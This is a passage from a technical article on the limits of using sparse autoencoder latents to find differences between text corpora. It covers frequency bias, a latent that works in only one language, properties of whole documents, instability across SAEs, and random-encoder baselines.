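One of those three designs is BatchTopK, which Jiang and colleagues believe Goodfire used. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, but its advantage may depend on the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50.

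Real language models don't store concepts as random directions, so these percentages are weak evidence about Goodfire's SAE. The bias towards common features probably applies to it too, because training rewards an SAE for reducing its average error. This bias depends on how common a property is in the SAE's training data, not in the corpora under study. A clause that appears in half of all legal contracts may have no latent if it is rare in the chatbot conversations the SAE was trained on.

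A latent may also exist but work in only one language. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text, with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Comparing English and French property listings with this latent would make living rooms seem far more common in England. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the reader model hasn't necessarily missed the information when a latent doesn't fire, since other latents may carry it.

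### Properties of whole documents and corpora

Some properties, most clearly factual correctness, aren't located in any particular token. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has the same form as the correct sentence with "Canberra", so the latents can differ in a useful way only if the reader model's activations encode the error.

For LLaVA-Next, the summarising baseline found that replies more often contain flawed reasoning (+5.3 points), answers without justification (+4.7) and serious factual errors (+2.3). None of the SAE's four verified hypotheses covers them. The 2.3-point difference could be chance, and counting errors requires a judge that can identify the right answer. But an analyst choosing between the two models would probably care more about flawed reasoning than about stray words.

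The order of an argument is also hard to see in latents, because max-pooling records that a latent fired but not where. A reply that states its conclusion first can look much the same as one that builds up to it. A language model that reads both replies can describe the difference directly.

Comparing latents one at a time can miss differences in variety, which is a property of the whole corpus. Suppose every story by model A opens with a storm, while model B uses fifty different openings equally often, including storms. The storm latent has a difference of 0.98. Each of the other 49 openings is only 0.02 more common in B, so the threshold removes them all. The resulting hypothesis would be that A opens with storms more often, not that its openings vary less. Comparing one pair of stories at a time can also miss this. Google DeepMind's agent could detect that Gemini 3 Flash kept reusing a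 name because it read several stories by the same model.

Jiang and colleagues worked under a limit of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, which excludes most reports and court rulings. Leaving out long texts can bias a comparison of chatbots. If one chatbot writes more replies above the limit, the analysis drops the replies in which it differs most. An analyst who runs the reader model independently can process longer texts. Splitting documents into sections also avoids the limit, but it hides problems such as a conclusion that contradicts the introduction.

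### Different SAEs, different latents

Another SAE for the same reader model may divide up the text differently. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in the amount of training data. They matched each latent to one in a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, first by comparing encoders and then decoders. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both comparisons and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The table gives the proportion of shared latents for two SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B.

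| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that two SAEs have learned the same latents. The SAEs look more alike under a looser standard, which only requires a latent to have the same partner in the encoder and decoder comparisons. With 50 million tokens, 83.5% of BatchTopK latents met this standard. But such partners can have little in common. In one ReLU example, a latent for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

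Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that even SAEs trained on identical data learn substantially different latents if their random starting values differ. According to a more recent study that they also cite, the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and together they cover similar regions of the activation space in each training run.

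Two SAEs may rank different latents for the same pair of corpora but still lead to similar hypotheses. One might have a single latent for tables, while the other has separate latents for vertical bars, header rows and column names. A summariser could write "uses more tables" from either list. The judge's check doesn't depend on the SAE, so differences between SAEs cast little doubt on a hypothesis that has passed it.

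Instability matters more for differences missing from the list, because another SAE might have found them. An analyst could run two SAEs on the same layer and compare the lists. The reader model, which uses much of the compute, would still process each document only once. A hypothesis that appears on both lists is less likely to depend on a quirk of one SAE, although its wording could still be wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly point out that a latent's recurrence across SAEs doesn't show that anyone has interpreted it correctly.

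### Comparisons with partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much training contributes to an SAE's scores on real text. They made three restricted versions, mainly for Gemma 2 2B. One froze a random encoder, another froze a random decoder, and the third let the decoder move only slightly from its random starting point. The rest of each network trained normally. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on how well labels predict where latents fire, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of whether a few latents can identify a given concept, the restricted versions scored 0.69 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

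The random encoder is the most relevant to corpus comparison because the encoder determines where each latent fires. The scores may be high because the language model already represents similar texts with nearby vectors, so even a random direction can pick out related passages. A label that fits is therefore weak evidence that training produced a latent for a concept the reader model uses.

The tests may be too insensitive to show what training adds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored the same SAE five times and found that label scores varied little. A gap of at least 0.016 was reliable on that SAE, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. But when the paper compared four variants of one SAE design, only seven of 34 measures could distinguish them with confidence, and the label score was not among the seven. Two SAEs can therefore have similar label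 scores even if one is better.

A latent is useful for listing differences as long as it detects the same property consistently in both corpora. One that fires on tables can be used to count tables even if it started as a random direction. The random baselines therefore cast more doubt on claims about how the reader model works than on counts of what the texts contain. They also suggest running the whole pipeline on the same corpora with a random-encoder SAE. If the verified differences were as large as those from a trained SAE, most of the pipeline's performance would come from the reader model and the language models that write and check the hypotheses.
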